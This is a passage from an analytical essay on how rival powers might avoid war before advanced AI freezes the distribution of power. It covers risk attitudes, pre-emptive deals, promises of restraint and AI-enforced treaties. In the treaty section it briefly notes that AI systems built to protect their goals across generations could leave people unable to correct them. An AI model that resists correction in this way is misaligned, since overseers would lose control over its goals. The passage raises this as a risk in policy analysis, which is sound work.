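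The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control nuclear weapons.

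An incident channel could help with the misunderstandings that worry Kreps, and human control of weapons could reduce the risk of sudden automated war that worries Brundage. Neither measure limits how far ahead one country may get, or what it may do with its lead. If East and West had the same arrangements, West could call East to ask about a suspicious cyberattack, but it would be no surer of its share after the freeze.

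## Certain shares, gambles and agreements made before the freeze

West might care more about a secure share than a larger one. The fourth premise of the argument for attacking is that the gain from changing one's standing outweighs the losses and the risk. The earlier calculations tested this by comparing averages, which treats a guaranteed half of the solar system as equal to an even chance of getting all of it. Few people would treat their own savings that way, and a government might not either.

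### When a smaller certain share is better

Suppose West can either accept 40 percent of everything permanently or start a war it has a 60 percent chance of winning. The war would destroy a tenth of the total. The winner would keep the remaining 90 percent, and the loser would get nothing.

If value is proportional to resources, the war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to West, so West fights rather than accept a safe share of 0.4. If value is the square root of resources, four times the resources are only twice as good. The war is then worth 0.6 × √0.9 = 0.569 and the safe share √0.4 = 0.632, so West keeps the peace.

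West's wants might also have an upper limit. Suppose value equals w/(w + 1), where w is West's wealth as a multiple of everything that exists today. If total wealth stayed at today's level, peace would be worth 0.286 and war 0.284, so West would be nearly indifferent between them. If technology multiplied the total by 100, peace would be worth 0.98 and war only 0.59, because 40 percent of the new total would already give West nearly everything it wanted. With square-root values, growth would not favor peace in this way, because it would raise the value of peace and war in the same proportion.

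The table shows how likely victory would have to be for West to prefer war. The last column assumes the hundredfold growth.

| West's permanent share without war | Value proportional to resources | Value is the square root | Value has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 67% | 99% |
| 30% | 33% | 58% | 98% |
| 10% | 11% | 33% | 92% |

Square-root values prevent war only if West's share is large enough. In the original example, West expected to end up with 30 percent, so a 60 percent chance of winning would be enough to make it attack. If it expected only 10 percent, a chance slightly better than one in three would be enough.

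Many people may be more cautious than this. The US government's 2023 guidelines for weighing costs and benefits assumed a stronger dislike of risk, at least for ordinary changes in income. By that standard, West would need about an 82 percent chance of winning to give up a safe 40 percent, even if defeat left it with 5 percent.

### Which values favour a gamble

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) asks which moral views make value proportional to resources. The clearest example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing they contain. On this view, the value of happy lives in one galaxy doesn't depend on what happens in another, so twice as many galaxies can be twice as good.

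Such views can favour extreme gambles. One of the essays compares a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system with a gamble that offers a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly ideal future across all reachable galaxies, and extinction otherwise. There are about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the gamble is worth some 200,000 galaxies on average, and a proportional view ranks it far above the safe utopia. But someone who holds that view could also accept a moral rule against taking such gambles. Likewise, West's leaders might think a war worth the risk on average but refuse to start one because they thought it wrong.

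Most governments probably don't have proportional values. A state that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and prosperous could do that with a small part of the solar system. But some aims have no limit, such as spreading an ideology as widely as possible, and others depend on rank. If West cared only about being stronger than East, a 40 percent share would be worth no more to it than nothing, so it would prefer any chance of victory.

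Limited wants don't guarantee caution either. MacAskill points out that the limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. One civilisation can change that total only slightly, and over such a small range, the added value is almost proportional to the added resources. Suppose West values the universe at the square root of all the well-used resources in it. There are already 1,000 units elsewhere, and East and West are dividing 1 more. Accepting 40 percent then adds 0.0063 to the value of the universe, while war adds 0.0085 on average. West would fight, just as it would with proportional values.

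West might also care what East does with its share. Some views count good and bad things separately and limit how much each can matter. MacAskill says that on a natural version of such a view, the future would lose more than half of its potential value if people used even one part in 10^22 of their resources for bad ends. If West believed this, it could be content with its own 40 percent and still attack because of what it expected East to do with the other 60.

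### Trades between different values

Rivals who want different things can often do better than splitting every resource in the same proportion. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that each may expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. For example, if West has limited wants and East values each additional galaxy as much as the last, West could take a comfortable share close to home and leave East most of the distant galaxies.

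But resources are also a source of strength. One percent of everything might satisfy West, but West could defend it against East only if attackers needed more than 99 times the defenders' resources to win. West might therefore insist on a much larger share than it would otherwise want.

Some trades don't require either side to give up resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls things that everyone values, whoever provides them, "moral public goods". Suppose East has 60 units to spend and West has 40. A unit spent on a state's own projects is worth 1 to that state and nothing to the other, while a unit spent on a shared project is worth 0.7 to each. If each spends only on its own projects, West gets 40. If both spend everything on the shared project, each gets 70, which is more than the 54 West could expect from war. Both states gain from this trade even though value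 here is proportional to resources.

But West could get 82 by spending on itself while East kept funding the shared project, and East would be tempted to do the same. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes trade between people who only partly agree about ethics as the most likely route to a very good future. For trades made before a freeze, that route depends on whether the parties can enforce them afterwards.

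### How much waiting costs

Agreements take time to negotiate, and a party that cares about the distant future might worry about what it loses during the negotiations. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, every year some galaxies move out of reach of any ship leaving Earth, even one travelling at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that about 3 galaxies a year become unreachable, or roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

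| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies, but a given delay puts about the same proportion of them out of reach at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology being right about the acceleration of the universe's expansion, which Ord does not regard as settled.

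Ord sees little reason to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, if a war between East and West carried a 1 percent risk of destroying both, avoiding it would justify waiting about 50 million years. The stars would keep burning in the meantime, but they give off less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, and Ord thinks an advanced civilisation might be able to extract much more energy from the rest.

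This reasoning appeals only to patient governments. A government that discounts the future at 3 percent a year values a distant prize 3 percent less for each year of delay, which is 150 million times the physical loss. Patient governments also have the most to gain from a permanent claim, so those most willing to wait also have the strongest motive to grab one.

Ord's figures describe what is lost if everybody waits, but a side that waits alone can lose far more. In the earlier calculation, where holdings doubled every eight months, West would lose 24 percentage points of the solar system if it waited a year and East did not. If both waited, neither would lose anything noticeable. The small loss from waiting together is therefore a good reason to sign a moratorium, but not to observe one that a rival might be breaking.

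MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time, so that people can first work out how to govern space. East and West would give up almost nothing if both obeyed it. But they would have to detect cheating before the launch, because a probe travelling close to the speed of light would be very hard to catch.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

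A dislike of risk makes other agreements easier too. In the war described above, East has a 40 percent chance of winning. If both sides have proportional values, they both prefer peace to war only if West's permanent share is between 54 and 64 percent. If both have square-root values, that range widens to between 32 and 86 percent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China could exchange promises before either knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Each would promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. If value is proportional to the share held, the two options are equally good, so the argument relies on additional shares being worth less and less, or on the damage that a race would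 do. If value instead grows with the square root of the share, and having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth 0.447 and the gamble 0.2.

Diminishing value also helps the sides reach an agreement when both are overconfident. Suppose East thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning everything and West thinks it has a 40 percent chance. If each side's value is proportional to its share, East would want at least 80 percent and West at least 40, so no split would satisfy both. If value rises with the square root of the share, East would settle for 64 percent and West for 16, leaving a fifth of the total to bargain over.

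Such a deal challenges the fourth premise, because it replaces a gamble with a certain share, and the fifth, because it offers both sides more than they expect from the race. Each side has to trust the other, because neither knows which will later have the power to break the deal. If East wins the race before there is a way to enforce the deal, East has nothing more to gain from it, and West faces the commitment problem from the bargaining model.

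Timing is also a problem for such an agreement. Uncertainty about the winner is greatest in the early years, when few officials believe in a freeze. By the time more of them believe in it, they may have a good idea who will win. If East's chance had risen to 95 percent, it would want at least 90 percent of everything, even with square-root values.

A partial deal could still reduce waste. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and East and West agree that each will get at least 40 whoever wins. They then compete only for the remaining 20. In the earlier example, two equal rivals together spent half of what they were competing for, so the waste would fall from 50 to 10.

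### Promising not to crush a rival

A side with a clear lead can still promise not to crush the other, but *Demonstrating Restraint* gives several reasons to doubt such a promise. A leading country's present behaviour may reveal little about what it would do once nobody could stop it, and penalties that seem heavy now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took over or if power changed the existing ones.

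Sacrifices made to show goodwill don't solve the problem. Suppose a preventive attack by West would do East 10 units of harm. Crushing West later would be worth 50 units to an aggressive East and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained East would give up as much as 10 units to avert the attack. An aggressive East would give up as much as 60, because it would also be protecting its chance to crush West. West therefore can't tell which kind of East it faces by seeing East make a sacrifice.

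A penalty for breaking a promise works better, because East incurs it only if it attacks. In the *Demonstrating Restraint* model, the penalty must be at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain, here 50. Damage to East's reputation would probably be a much smaller penalty. Voters might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign enemy, and other states could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

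Laws could make a surprise attack somewhat harder to launch, but they might not cover AI weapons. A 2014 bill would have required US presidents to consult Congress before significant conflicts, but it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A surprise attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition.

Other, more speculative schemes would impose larger penalties. East could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. The arrangement would have to be indefinite, because if East got the chips back after ten years, it could wait and attack then. Even so, East might seize the chips during the attack, or become so rich that it no longer cared about losing them.

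East could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. West would have to be sure that the controls worked, that East had few weapons without them, and that East couldn't unlock the weapons by faking an attack. Weapons that switch off outside East's territory might be easier to trust, since their controls only have to detect location, not who started the war.

West may not need complete reassurance, however. Suppose it would attack only if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that East would crush it. West thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that East would then gain one, and a 50 percent chance that East would then use it against West. The overall chance is 12.5 percent, so West attacks. If East's promises and safeguards lower the last figure from 50 to 30 percent, the overall chance falls to 7.5 percent and West holds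 back. But if West were already certain that East would gain the advantage, East would have to lower that figure to 10 percent or less.

This kind of restraint weakens the fourth premise by making it less dangerous for West to do nothing, and a truly reliable promise would count against the fifth. But West, as the laggard, has to trust East much more than East has to trust West, because East can abandon the safeguards if it gains its advantage before they work.

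Even a perfectly reliable promise would protect only West's survival, so it would leave the race for the minerals untouched.

### Treaties enforced by AI

An AI-enforced treaty could cover both survival and the division of resources. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how two countries might set one up. They would train an AI that understands the treaty and has the goal of enforcing it. All military and police AI systems and robots in both countries would obey the treaty and consult this AI when the treaty's meaning was unclear. The countries would keep copies of the original AI in several places and reload it from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal.

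This is the most direct challenge to the fifth premise, because the machines would keep a promise even after the stronger side came to regret it. MacAskill thinks both countries might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of war or economic conflict. But each would need to verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. He relies on future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, to make this possible. East and West would then have to trust the inspection methods, which one of them might have invented, more than they trust each other.

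*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that, besides inspecting the systems East declares, West would have to be confident that East had no secret ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. Suppose West thinks there is a 10 percent chance that East has a hidden data centre, and inspectors would find it nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. West might accept that risk in a treaty it could leave, but want a lower risk before signing a permanent one.

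East's systems would also have to avoid designing successors that ignored the treaty, or inventing weapons that people could use without AI. Making an AI protect its goals through many generations could itself be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in those goals.

The changeover would also be risky. If West handed its forces over to treaty-bound machines in year eight and East did so in year nine, only East's forces would be free to attack during the year between. Converting a tenth of the forces at a time would limit what either side could gain by cheating at any one step. But if East developed superintelligence halfway through, it could stop converting its forces when half of West's were already unable to break the treaty.

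### Would planning a settlement start a rush?

Each of these agreements would need a start date, so planning one could cause the rush it was meant to prevent. Backdating the baseline would remove the reward for rushing, and so would refusing to recognise late claims, as in Antarctica, provided the two sides could enforce it. They could also divide everything by a fixed rule that ignored existing holdings, such as equal shares.

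But they would still have to negotiate the rule, and what each could demand would depend on what it could get by fighting. With proportional values and a 60 percent chance of winning, West would accept no less than 54 percent. If it first built enough weapons to raise its chance to 70 percent, it would accept no less than 63 percent. A permanent gain of nine percentage points could justify a very large arms build-up, and East would have the same incentive. Settling the shares quickly would give both sides less time to arm.

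An agreement can also set a deadline for attacking. Suppose the treaty gives West 58 percent and will make war impossible from year ten. In year eight, a new weapon raises West's chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent. West now expects 63 percent from a war and has two years left to start one. The terms must therefore stay better than war for both sides until enforcement begins, which is easier if the gap between signing and enforcement is short.

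Temporary bans can just postpone the rush. If a ban on claiming minerals expired in year ten, both sides could spend those years building ships and launch them the day it ended. A ban that lasted until both sides agreed on a replacement would have no fixed end date, but whichever side gained from the delay could block every replacement.

The objection is weaker if a freeze is coming anyway. Without a treaty, East and West would still face a deadline, but they would know less about when it would come and what the other side planned to do. A treaty is most likely to make matters worse if it takes effect long before power would otherwise have frozen, or if the negotiations alert governments that had not been expecting a freeze.
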